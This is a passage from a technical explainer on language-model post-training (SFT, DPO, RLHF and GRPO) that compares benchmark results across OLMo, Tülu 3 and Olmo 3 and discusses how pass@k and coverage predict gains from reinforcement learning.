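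After reinforcement learning, the model scored below GPT-3 on the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP, on HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation. Because GPT-3 is the base model, these comparisons do not separate the losses caused by SFT from those caused by reinforcement learning.

The remedy was to add a third term to the objective:

E[r(y)] − β KL(p ‖ p_SFT) + γ E[log p(x)]

where x is ordinary pretraining text and γ sets the weight of the new term. In effect, the model continues some of its pretraining during RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the losses and left the contractors' preferences almost unchanged.

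The version whose benchmark performance fell already had the KL penalty, which probably could not have prevented all of the decline. The penalty measures drift only on responses to the training prompts, few of which resemble a translation benchmark, and it pulls the model towards the SFT checkpoint, which may already have lost some of the base model's ability. Training on pretraining text adds a separate constraint. Other developers average the weights of several models or train on the SFT and DPO losses together.

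### OLMo-7B and Tülu 3

DPO can have a similar drawback. OLMo-7B, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, went through SFT and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset that uses scores from a GPT model to label which response is better. DPO raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 57.0 to 69.3 and its TruthfulQA score from 41.2 to 52.0. It also cut the share of toxic responses on the ToxiGen test from 14.4 to 1.7 per cent.

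During the same stage, the GSM8K score fell from 15.5 to 11.0, still above the base model's 8.5. The score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, fell from 35.2 to 21.7. The base model had scored 32.3 on TydiQA, so DPO lowered the score by much more than SFT had raised it. Other scores changed less, with MMLU down by about one point.

It isn't clear how much of the TydiQA drop is lost ability and how much is a change in how the model phrases its answers. The AlpacaEval gain also calls for some caution, because it was measured with the older version of the test, which doesn't correct for length. A developer who looked only at chat quality, toxicity and truthfulness would have called this DPO stage a clear success.

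DPO on OLMo-7B used a β of 0.1. Under the ideal solution, a reward difference of 1 should multiply the odds of the preferred response over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, even though judges would prefer that response only 73 per cent of the time. A model that reached this solution would move very far from its SFT checkpoint. Real runs stop much earlier, so the learning rate and the amount of data also limit the movement.

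*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports results for a much larger model, with 405 billion parameters. The preference data compared responses from the Tülu 3 SFT model with those from other models. The 405-billion-parameter model's average score on nine tests, excluding safety, rose from 76.3 after SFT to 79.0 after DPO and 80.0 after RLVR.

A few tests account for most of this. AlpacaEval rose from 30.4 to 49.8 during DPO, which accounts for about four-fifths of that stage's gain in the average. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DPO lowered the score from 63.4 to 59.9, and RLVR raised it to 67.3, which accounts for about four-fifths of that stage's gain. IFEval improved more evenly, from 82.4 to 85.0 and then to 86.0. PopQA, which measures recall of facts, stayed within 0.3 points throughout.

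The average over six safety tests was highest after SFT, at 87.7, then fell to 85.5 after DPO and rose to 86.7 after RLVR. These changes are small, and Lambert and colleagues report that the overall average, which includes safety, increased at every stage. But someone who saw only the overall average would assume that safety had improved too.

### Olmo 3: learning from the difference between two responses

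Olmo 3, from late 2025, offers the best published evidence on what preference training adds to SFT. For each prompt in the reasoning model's preference data, Qwen3 32B, a strong model from Alibaba, generated the preferred response, and Qwen3 0.6B, a very weak one, generated the rejected response. Neither response came from the SFT model. No judge was needed to rank them because the larger model's response is usually better.

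Ettinger and colleagues then trained two copies of a development version of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, one with more SFT on the preferred responses alone and the other with DPO on the pairs. The table gives the average over ten tests and six of the individual scores.

| Test | After SFT | After more SFT on the preferred responses | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
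| AIME 2025 | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| GPQA | 45.1 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| MMLU | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 83.9 | 80.2 | 82.8 |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

More SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven and lowered MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and IFEval. It lowered IFEval slightly more than the extra SFT did.

The extra SFT failed even though Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these tests, well above the model that imitated it. The researchers suspect that its responses were weaker than the ones the model had already seen in its first round of SFT. Imitation copies everything about a response, including its faults and habits of style. The DPO update subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the preferred one's, so the effects of whatever the two responses have in common partly cancel. This leaves the difference between a strong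 model's reasoning and a weak one's, which can be useful even when the strong response isn't good enough to imitate.

Experiments on the non-reasoning version support this. The team first updated an older preference dataset by using better models to write the responses. The average after DPO was 55.4, no better than the 55.5 from the old data, probably because both responses in a pair were now good. Making the rejected responses worse raised the average, first to 56.3 by adding responses from weak models, then to 57.4 by also choosing the worst response as the rejected one. Combining these pairs with the Qwen3 pairs raised it to 60.4.

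DPO on the Qwen3 pairs alone lowered the IFEval score from 83.2 to 78.6, while DPO on the combined data left it at 83.0. The choice of pairs can therefore largely prevent DPO from weakening precise instruction-following.

More preference pairs do not always help. Scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle test, stopped improving at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data lowered them or had no effect. Scores on AIME 2024 were still rising at that point. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, because no single size suits every skill.

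### Reinforcement learning after DPO

Ettinger and colleagues found that RLVR alone did not match DPO followed by RLVR. They ran the same reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps from two checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, one taken after SFT and one after DPO. The average score over ten tests was 70.1 after SFT. DPO alone raised it to 72.7, RLVR alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by RLVR to 74.1. Using both added 4.0 points, slightly less than the 4.4-point sum of the separate gains.

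Starting RLVR from the DPO model matched or beat starting it straight from the SFT model. The DPO route was clearly better on GPQA (50.2 against 42.7) and BIG-Bench Hard (86.8 against 83.2). The SFT route was ahead by 0.2 points on ZebraLogic and 0.5 on IFEval, but these are single runs, and differences that small are within the usual variation. Where RLVR trained a skill directly, as with one set of maths problems, the two routes ended close together. On AlpacaEval, the DPO model kept its lead.

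The DPO model also had higher pass@k than the SFT model on AIME, for k up to 32, even though its outputs were less varied by the usual measure. DPO therefore did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve in a few tries. In terms of the worked example, the preference pairs seem to have made some good but rare responses more common, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reward.

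A model that scores lower after DPO can also end up better after RLVR. In the preference data for the non-reasoning model, preferred responses tended to be longer than rejected ones, sometimes by more than 500 tokens, and DPO taught the model to write at length. Removing chat pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens made answers shorter and lowered maths scores after DPO. At 7 billion parameters, though, the model with shorter answers improved more steadily during RLVR and outperformed the other by the end. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that it made better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed for each response during reinforcement learning.

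Olmo 3's RLVR stage has no KL penalty. The team dropped it to allow larger changes and reports that training remained stable. Without the penalty, the formula for p* does not apply, and the instruction-tuned model affects this stage only through the weights it passed on.

### Olmo 3's scores by stage

The table gives scores for the two finished 32-billion-parameter models. The reasoning model has a fourth score, from its longer RLVR run.

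| Test | Reasoning model: SFT → DPO → RLVR → longer RLVR | Non-reasoning model: SFT → DPO → RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 → 78.1 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 → 83.3 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| ZebraLogic | 70.5 → 74.5 → 76.0 → 80.1 | 30.6 → 51.1 → 61.7 |
| IFBench (less familiar checkable instructions) | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 → 68.1 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |
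| MMLU | 85.3 → 85.2 → 85.4 → 86.4 | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 |
| PopQA | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 → 30.9 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
| Safety | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 → 83.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

Most of the knowledge that MMLU measures was in place after SFT. The non-reasoning model gained most of its maths ability later, with its AIME score rising from 8.2 after SFT to 57.9 in the finished model. PopQA scores rose during DPO in both models and then fell during RLVR, ending below the SFT score in the reasoning model. In the non-reasoning model, AlpacaEval rose from 42.2 to 69.7 during DPO and fell to 59.8 during RLVR, while IFEval hardly changed (87.7 after SFT, 87.3 after DPO and 88.8 after RLVR).

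The two models' safety scores moved in opposite directions. The reasoning model gained almost 19 points between SFT and the end of the longer RLVR run, although the four categories of prompts in that stage did not include safety. The non-reasoning model lost 3.2 points during DPO, even though its DPO data included more than 26,000 safety prompts, and then recovered 0.6. Tülu 3 followed a similar pattern. DPO also seems unreliable for adding safety behaviour later, since some attempts to use it to add refusals to a finished assistant have failed.

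A second round of SFT had a larger effect on safety than either DPO stage. This round trains the non-reasoning model, starting from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint. At 7 billion parameters, it raised the safety score from 65.8 to 89.5. DPO then raised the score to 89.9, and RLVR lowered it to 87.6.

### Risk preferences that SFT may have set

Benchmark scores measure what developers are trying to improve. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) instead examined how models choose between gambles, which Olmo 3's later stages did not target. In one question, the model picks between an 80 per cent chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500. Other versions replace the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, turn gains into losses, or ask for an explanation. The study covered 20 models, including Olmo 3 checkpoints from each stage of post-training.

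The researchers summarized each checkpoint's choices with a small model from behavioural economics. One of its parameters describes attitude to risk, where 1 is neutral and lower values are more cautious. When the odds were stated, DPO and RLVR barely changed this parameter from its value after SFT. It stayed at 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter non-reasoning model and at 1.33 for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, it rose from 1.27 after SFT to 1.33 after DPO and was still 1.33 after RLVR.

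The difference between the two smaller models, 0.88 against 1.27, was already present after SFT. The non-reasoning model's SFT started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, so the second round of SFT must have produced the difference. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect from DPO or reinforcement learning, and they hypothesize that SFT is the main source of the difference.

The rule about odds predicts this. Preference pairs about maths, code and chat give little reason to reward a cautious choice over a bold one. Two responses with equal reward keep the odds they had after SFT, so a trait that the later data neither rewards nor penalises should remain largely unchanged.

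The pattern was weaker when the models saw past payoffs instead of odds. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model became far more consistent after DPO. A parameter for how firmly it chose between gains rose from about 22 to 1,000, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed. The estimate of its attitude to risk rose from 0.78 to 0.98 after DPO, then fell to 0.73 after RLVR. A model shown past payoffs has to estimate the odds before it can compare the gambles. DPO had improved this model's mathematical reasoning, so the change after DPO may reflect calculation more than taste for risk.

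The test also uses only three basic gambles, and several fitted values are at the limit of their range, where it could not detect further change. The results are reasonable evidence that SFT can set a trait that later stages do not change, but the test is too narrow to show that SFT settled Olmo 3's attitude to risk in general.

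## Choosing the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning starts

SFT produces many checkpoints, from different points in a run and from runs with different data and settings. Developers usually take only one into reinforcement learning, and they tend to pick the one with the best benchmark scores. This assumes that the best model before reinforcement learning will also be the best after it.

The starting checkpoint matters, since both mid-training and DPO improved the results of later reinforcement learning. It is less clear what makes one SFT checkpoint a better start than another. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the DeepSeek R1 report, which calls an initial round of SFT necessary, with the Llama 4 report, which warns that too much SFT can constrain later reinforcement learning.

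### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most experiments on this question use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on maths problems. One update has four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, commonly between 4 and 16.
2. A program scores each answer, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score. The result is the answer's advantage. The original version also divides it by the group's standard deviation.
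4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

If one answer in a group of four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.43 turns these into 1.73 and −0.58. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would have an advantage of only 0.58. A correct answer therefore gets a larger advantage on a prompt where the model usually fails.

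If all four answers are wrong, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0, so the prompt teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all four are correct. When the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G independent answers contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The chance that a group of 16 attempts includes both successes and failures is almost 1 for a problem the model solves half the time, but 0.008 for one it solves once in 2,000 tries. Some training recipes save computation by skipping prompts that the model almost always or almost never solves, but this does not teach the model to solve the hard ones.

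### Two models with different prospects

Suppose a developer has to choose which of two SFT models to train with groups of 16. Model A is good at half the problems and hopeless at the rest, while Model B is mediocre at all of them.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving a problem | 0.6 on half, 0.0005 on the other half | 0.2 on every problem |
| Pass@1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Pass@16 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
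| Problems per 1,000 whose group has both correct and wrong answers | 504 | 972 |

An ordinary benchmark would favour model A by ten points, but reinforcement learning would have almost twice as many problems to learn from if it started from model B. On the half of the problems that model A almost never solves, about one in 2,000 of its answers is correct, so a group would need about 1,400 answers to have an even chance of including a correct one.

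If reinforcement learning raised the success rate to 0.9 on every problem that gave a signal and didn't change the others, model A would finish near 0.45 and model B near 0.88. In real training, what a model learns on easy problems can also help it with harder ones. Model A could therefore improve on some of the half of the problems that gave it no signal, but the size of this effect is hard to predict.

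### Coverage and pass@k

Pass@k is the average over all problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that a single sampled answer is correct. For large k, this expression rises steeply when p is small and then flattens. Raising p from 0.0005 to 0.05 on one problem increases its pass@16 from 0.01 to 0.56, while raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 on another barely changes its pass@16. Training can therefore improve pass@1 while lowering pass@16, by making the model more reliable on easy problems but less likely to solve hard ones.

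Researchers usually estimate pass@k from more than k answers. If c of n sampled answers are correct, the estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. One correct answer in 256, for example, gives an estimated pass@64 of 0.25.

Coverage has a formal definition that compares the model with the source of its SFT data. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, write it as

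Cov_N = Pr[p_data(y) / p(y) ≥ N]

where y is a response drawn from the data source, p_data(y) is its probability under that source, and p(y) is its probability under the model. This is the share of the source's responses that the model makes at least N times rarer, so a lower number means better coverage. If the source gives a certain solution one time in ten and the model gives it one time in 500, the ratio is 50. That solution counts as missing at N = 20 but not at N = 100.

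An earlier theorem shows that if Cov_N is at most one half, taking the best of 2N ln(1/ε) samples is enough to bring the average reward within Cov_N + ε of the data source's. With N = 100, Cov_N = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, about 600 samples are enough to bring it within 0.15.

Researchers usually cannot compute p_data, so Malladi and colleagues use pass@k at large k as a substitute for coverage. The two measures can disagree, because a model that solves a problem by a method absent from the SFT data gains in pass@k but not in coverage as defined here.

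### Why reinforcement learning after imitation helps

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple task to show how a model with a poor score can be an excellent starting point. The model must multiply a list of numbers, each 1 or −1. A fraction q of the training examples include the running product at each step, and the rest give only the final answer.

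The model quickly learns the long method, but finding the product in a single step is too hard for it. It ends up copying the mixture, giving long, correct answers a fraction q of the time and short guesses otherwise. Half the guesses are correct, so its accuracy on sampled answers is (1 + q)/2. If the model instead always picks the most probable next token and q is below one third, it always gives a short answer and does no better than chance.

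Now suppose the model trains only on its own correct answers. All the long answers survive, but only half of the short ones do, so the share of long answers becomes

2q / (1 + q)

The odds of a long answer double in every round, so a share of 5 per cent grows to about 10, 17, 30 and then 46 per cent. The share passes one third in the fourth round, and the model's most probable answer becomes long and correct.

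Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified model and a simpler algorithm than GRPO, and they see the same pattern in small transformers. With lists of 50 numbers and q at 0.25, a transformer trained to imitate nearly 13 million sequences was still no more accurate than chance when it gave its most probable answer. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100 per cent after relatively few sequences.

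Reinforcement learning can amplify the long method, in which the model shows its working, only if the model has already learned it by imitation. Starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes made answers longer without making them correct. In an experiment on multiplying seven-digit numbers, 10 per cent of the examples showed the working, but the model never learned the long method from imitation, so reinforcement learning could not amplify it.

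The same effect appeared in Llama 3.2 3B when it was fine-tuned on GSM8K with step-by-step working in only 5 per cent of the examples. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained on full working. GRPO quickly closed the gap, even when it started from the checkpoint saved after the first pass through the data. Accuracy then kept rising, and the answers no longer resembled the SFT examples. The researchers suspect that these later gains draw on pretraining, which their theory does not cover.

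SFT data can also determine which methods are available to reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, with 11 numbers relabelled as arbitrary symbols. Half the problems required calculating the result of a chain of operations, and half required finding the unknown number at the start of one. Working forwards suits the first type, and working backwards suits the second. Their three SFT datasets differed only in which method the solutions used.

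| Method in the SFT data | Accuracy after SFT (2–5 operations) | Accuracy after GRPO (6–9 operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 80% | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 80% | About 50% |
| Both, chosen at random | About 80% | At least 95% |

The second test is harder, so the lower scores do not mean that GRPO made the models worse. More importantly, three models with the same score after SFT scored very differently after GRPO. The model trained on both methods chose between them at random until GRPO taught it which to use for each problem. No new method emerged during reinforcement learning.

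These results also show a limit of the worked example with models A and B. The forwards-only model was almost perfect at calculating results, so its overall accuracy of 60 per cent means it found about a fifth of the unknown numbers. Many of its groups must therefore have contained both correct and wrong answers, yet it made almost no progress on those problems. Mixed groups give GRPO a signal, but the correct answers must also contain something worth reinforcing.

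### How well SFT scores predict the final result

Kang and colleagues ran the largest test of whether SFT scores predict the result of reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. They varied which SFT examples they used, how many, and the number of passes through them. They then trained each model with GRPO, using 16 answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The score was average pass@1 on seven maths benchmarks.

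In one set of experiments on Llama 3 8B, models that scored higher after SFT tended to score higher after reinforcement learning, but the SFT score explained only 43 per cent of the variation in final scores.

Repeating the same examples was one way to get an SFT score that misled about performance after reinforcement learning. Eight passes over the data gave a better SFT score than two, but visibly worse results after reinforcement learning. With Mistral NeMo 12B, SFT scores rose for up to four passes, while the final score stopped improving after two. In another comparison, on Llama 3 8B, training on fresh examples gave a score about 5 points lower than training on repeated ones after SFT, but about 6 points higher after reinforcement learning.

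For the same amount of SFT computation, two passes through half the examples usually give better results than one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. The damage came from making more than two passes.

SFT scores were also misleading when models were trained on the shortest solutions. The scores rose faster than with a random selection, but scores after reinforcement learning were clearly lower. Kang and colleagues explain that short solutions are closer to what the model already writes, so it learns them easily but gains less of the reasoning it needs later. Methods that select SFT data because it is easy or natural for the model may have the same weakness.

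The results for Qwen3 4B were harder to interpret. SFT raised its scores substantially, but after reinforcement learning most of the SFT models scored no better than the base model trained with reinforcement learning alone, and some scored much worse. SFT on the longest examples, or on a mixture of the longest and shortest, did improve the final result.

The researchers then tested two other predictors, pass@64 and the loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when a model fits its training examples too closely. The table gives rank correlations with the score after reinforcement learning, where 1 means that the predictor ranks the models in exactly the right order.

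| What varied between the SFT models | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | Not applicable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss cannot be used to compare models trained on different data, because a model will usually have a lower loss on examples that resemble its own training set. Pass@64 avoids this problem but takes more compute, because it requires at least 64 answers to every test problem. The study used 256.

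Pass@1's rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 is often good enough to weed out bad candidates. The size of pass@64's advantage is uncertain because each row is based on only 10 to 17 SFT models. The tests also leave out Qwen3 4B, where different kinds of SFT mostly led to similar final scores. The predictors' good results therefore come from the two models where the choice of SFT mattered most.

Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any SFT model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another candidate, then ranking the rest by pass@k. A developer who needs to predict the final score itself can run reinforcement learning from a few of the models and fit a line to the results.

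### TailSFT: stopping once an example is familiar

If coverage matters for reinforcement learning, SFT could optimize for it directly. The ordinary SFT loss keeps falling as the model makes an example response more probable, even when the model already produces that response easily. Since probabilities add up to 1, the increase takes probability from other responses, some of which may be useful.

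TailSFT reduces this effect by skipping examples on which the model has already made the most progress. Malladi and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. Before training, record the model's average loss per token on every example response.
2. At each training step, compute the current loss on each example in the batch.
3. Drop a chosen fraction of the batch, taking the examples whose losses have fallen furthest since the start.
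4. Update the model on the remaining examples with the ordinary SFT loss.

Suppose the loss on one response has fallen from 1.2 to 0.4, and the loss on another from 0.5 to 0.3. TailSFT drops the first response before the second, although the second now has the lower loss. This preserves some of the relative probabilities that the original model gave to correct answers. In a simplified setting where those relative probabilities are right, Malladi and colleagues prove that a well-tuned version of this rule gives coverage at least as good as ordinary SFT or a fixed cut-off on the loss.

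In an experiment on finding paths through a network, ordinary SFT had the best loss and the best pass@1, while three methods of skipping familiar examples all had much better pass@8. TailSFT was slightly worse than the other two. Every problem had the same number of valid paths, so the starting loss did not indicate which examples the model could learn more from.

The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, with 18 combinations of SFT data and benchmark. TailSFT raised pass@16 in 15 of them, while its effect on pass@1 was mixed. The largest gain was on a test of predicting a program's output, where pass@16 rose from 24.2 to 41.0. On one coding benchmark, however, TailSFT lowered both pass@1 and pass@16 by almost 3 points.

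GRPO then reached a higher pass@1 from the TailSFT checkpoint than from the ordinary one in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. The table shows the results for MBPP+, a test of short Python problems.

| SFT data and method | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode, ordinary SFT | 53.0 | 74.7 | 69.6 |
| Magicoder, ordinary SFT | 55.4 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
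| Magicoder, TailSFT | 54.6 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| BigCode, TailSFT | 51.4 | 78.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, ordinary SFT | 58.3 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| OpenCodeInstruct, TailSFT | 55.8 | 82.4 | 76.3 |

Ranking the six models by pass@16 before GRPO gives the same order as ranking them by their performance after it. Pass@1 is a much worse predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.54, and the model with the lowest pass@1 ranked third after GRPO. Pass@1 does correctly order the three models with ordinary SFT, and fails mainly when comparing different training methods. The perfect ranking by pass@16 is partly luck, because there are only six models and some of the gaps in pass@16 are smaller than the variation between runs.

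Malladi and colleagues also offer a check on whether TailSFT is worth trying. It compares the base model with one ordinary SFT model on problems that the base model sometimes solves, to estimate how much SFT raised pass@16 on some of them and lowered it on others. In 11 of the 18 combinations, the losses outweighed the gains. TailSFT improved pass@16 on those problems in ten of these 11 combinations and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also helped in several of the remaining seven combinations, so TailSFT may be worth trying even when the check doesn't favor it.

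### PriFT: using the original model to weight each token

Dropping whole examples is a fairly blunt way to protect coverage. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each response token its own weight in the SFT loss. In one version, the weight is the probability the model gave the token before SFT, so a token with probability 0.8 counts eight times as much as one with probability 0.1. The aim is to train on the examples without pulling the model too far from what it learned before SFT.

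An earlier method, DFT, uses the same kind of weight but takes the probability from the model as it trains, which creates a feedback loop. A token that starts with a high probability gets a large weight, which raises its probability and then its weight again, while an unlikely token's weight keeps shrinking. PriFT avoids this loop by computing the weights once, from a frozen copy of the original model.

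Relying on probability alone can favour trivial tokens, such as punctuation, over important but uncertain steps in an argument. A second version, PriFT-mass, therefore uses a token's rank among the alternatives. It adds up the original probabilities of all tokens no more likely than the target, and keeps the target in the loss if the total is at least 0.5. If the three options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the second stays in the loss because its total is 0.60 (0.35 + 0.25), while the third drops out because its total is only 0.25.

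The table shows results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over five maths benchmarks. Pass@1 is the average accuracy over 16 attempts. Wang and colleagues used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for the reinforcement learning.

| SFT method | Pass@1 before → after reinforcement learning | Pass@16 before → after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2 → 42.7 | 55.0 → 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 → 39.6 | 57.4 → 59.4 |
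| PriFT, probability version | 36.7 → 46.2 | 63.8 → 70.2 |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2 → 47.7 | 65.6 → 67.6 |

Both versions of PriFT led to higher pass@1 than ordinary SFT or DFT. PriFT-mass also had the best final scores on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B. These results support the idea that SFT should preserve more of what the original model could do.

The comparison between ordinary SFT and DFT counts against using pass@16 to predict performance after reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, DFT led by 13 points on pass@1 and 2 points on pass@16. Afterwards, it trailed by 3 points on pass@1 and 11 on pass@16. On the smaller model, DFT's lead on pass@1 shrank from 13.6 points to 3.0.

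A likely reason is that DFT made the model too certain. In a related maths model, DFT left many tokens with almost no plausible alternative, and the model's pass@k levelled off early as k grew. Sixteen answers may therefore be too few to show how little variety remained.

Reinforcement learning may also recover lost coverage. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B had a pass@16 of 66.4. Ordinary SFT lowered this to 55.0, but reinforcement learning then raised it to 70.2. After SFT, the model must still have been able to produce some of the missing solutions, even though it often failed to find them in 16 tries.

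### When pass@k is not enough

Most of this evidence comes from maths and code tasks, in models with at most 12 billion parameters. It isn't clear how well pass@k would predict results for much larger models, or for tasks such as open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer.

Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, report a similar but more qualified result for simulated robots trained to imitate demonstrations. They measured pass@k by repeating a task from the same starting position. Pass@k at large k peaked earlier in training than pass@1. Later checkpoints were more reliable in situations the robots could already handle but lost occasional successes in harder ones.

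When two checkpoints had similar pass@1, the one with the higher pass@k at large k did better after reinforcement learning. But pass@k at large k did not rank all the checkpoints correctly. Results for much earlier checkpoints, which had lower pass@1, depended on the task and the amount of reinforcement learning. On some tasks, a very early checkpoint overtook the others, but only with a large training budget.

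A developer with little compute may therefore do better to start from a reliable model, while one planning a long run has more reason to favour variety. In the worked example, training still has to raise model B's success rate from 0.2, and a short run might end before model B overtakes model A.

### Why a rising validation loss can be both a warning and a distraction

Held-out loss, also called validation loss, predicted later gains well in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. For agents, though, it can be a poor predictor of performance immediately after SFT. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, Ye, Blanchet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, using example searches and answers from a much larger model.

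Validation loss was lowest after the first pass through the data in 10 of 11 runs, but the best success rate always came after the third pass or later. Choosing checkpoints by validation loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 points. InstructGPT's developers had seen the same pattern.

These findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Suppose a question has two equally good first steps, each used in half of the example answers. One model gives each good step a probability of 0.45 and a mistake 0.10. Another gives the first good step 0.97, the second 0.02 and the mistake 0.01.

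The second model succeeds 99 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the first. But its average loss is higher, at 1.97 compared with 0.80, because it gives a very low probability to a step that appears in half the examples. The higher loss is harmless if only the current success rate matters.

The loss of variety becomes harmful if a later problem can be solved only with the second step. A group of 16 answers from the first model will almost certainly include that step, while a group from the second model will include it only 28 per cent of the time. A rising validation loss can therefore indicate lost variety even while the model's current score is still improving. The loss can also rise for less important reasons, such as growing confidence in one choice of words, so it is better used alongside pass@k than alone.

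The agent study was mainly about a different way to improve a model before reinforcement learning. In ordinary SFT, the smaller model is trained only on situations that the teacher model reached, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. Ye and colleagues let the smaller model begin a task, handed control to the teacher at a random point, and trained the smaller model on the teacher's next few steps.

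Having the teacher supply a few steps from each handover point worked better than collecting additional full demonstrations. On the Wikipedia questions, two teacher steps per handover point gave a success rate 0.5 points above the best model trained only on full demonstrations, at 20 per cent lower teacher cost. On command-line tasks, three steps gave a gain of 5.4 points at 83 per cent lower cost.

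The method also took less compute than going straight to reinforcement learning. Using single teacher steps, the model reached 50.4 per cent on a set of Wikipedia questions after the equivalent of 0.37 hours on an eight-GPU machine, while GRPO from the same starting model needed 1.67 hours to pass that score. This advantage depends on having a much stronger model to learn from, which a developer training the strongest model does not have. Ye and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning from the models trained this way, so it is unknown whether the extra SFT would also have made them better starting points.

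## How reasoning training weakens or restores instruction-following

Reasoning training can make a model much better at maths but worse at keeping to a word limit. It teaches the model to write out long working before its answer, either by imitating another model's working or through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Instruction-following scores fell sharply after such training in several models released in 2025, but rose in others, sometimes during reinforcement learning that didn't directly reward following instructions.

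### Losses after imitating reasoning

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, compared three instruction-tuned models with reasoning models that other developers had built from them. Their IFEval score is the share of prompts whose responses met every instruction. A language model scored the FollowBench responses because assessing whether they followed some of the instructions takes judgement.

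| Instruction-tuned model → reasoning model | IFEval | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.4 → 78.7 | 61.8 → 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B → s1-32B | 81.0 → 58.0 | 60.1 → 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B → OlympicCoder-32B | 80.0 → 57.1 | 59.1 → 46.7 |

IFEval has 541 prompts, so the standard error of each score is at most about two points, and losses of 12 to 23 points are far too large to be due to chance.

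In these three reasoning models, a later round of SFT undid part of what the earlier training had taught. Their developers used only SFT on long reasoning traces, without reinforcement learning, the best-known way to make a reasoning model.

The Llama model's training data may explain this. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes about 800,000 examples, of which 22 per cent were general requests and nearly all the rest were maths and code. General examples averaged about 1,400 tokens and maths examples about 6,100, so general requests supplied only about 6 per cent of the tokens. Since the SFT loss is a sum over tokens, very little of the training signal came from requests like those in IFEval.

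### Comparing SFT and reinforcement learning from the same start

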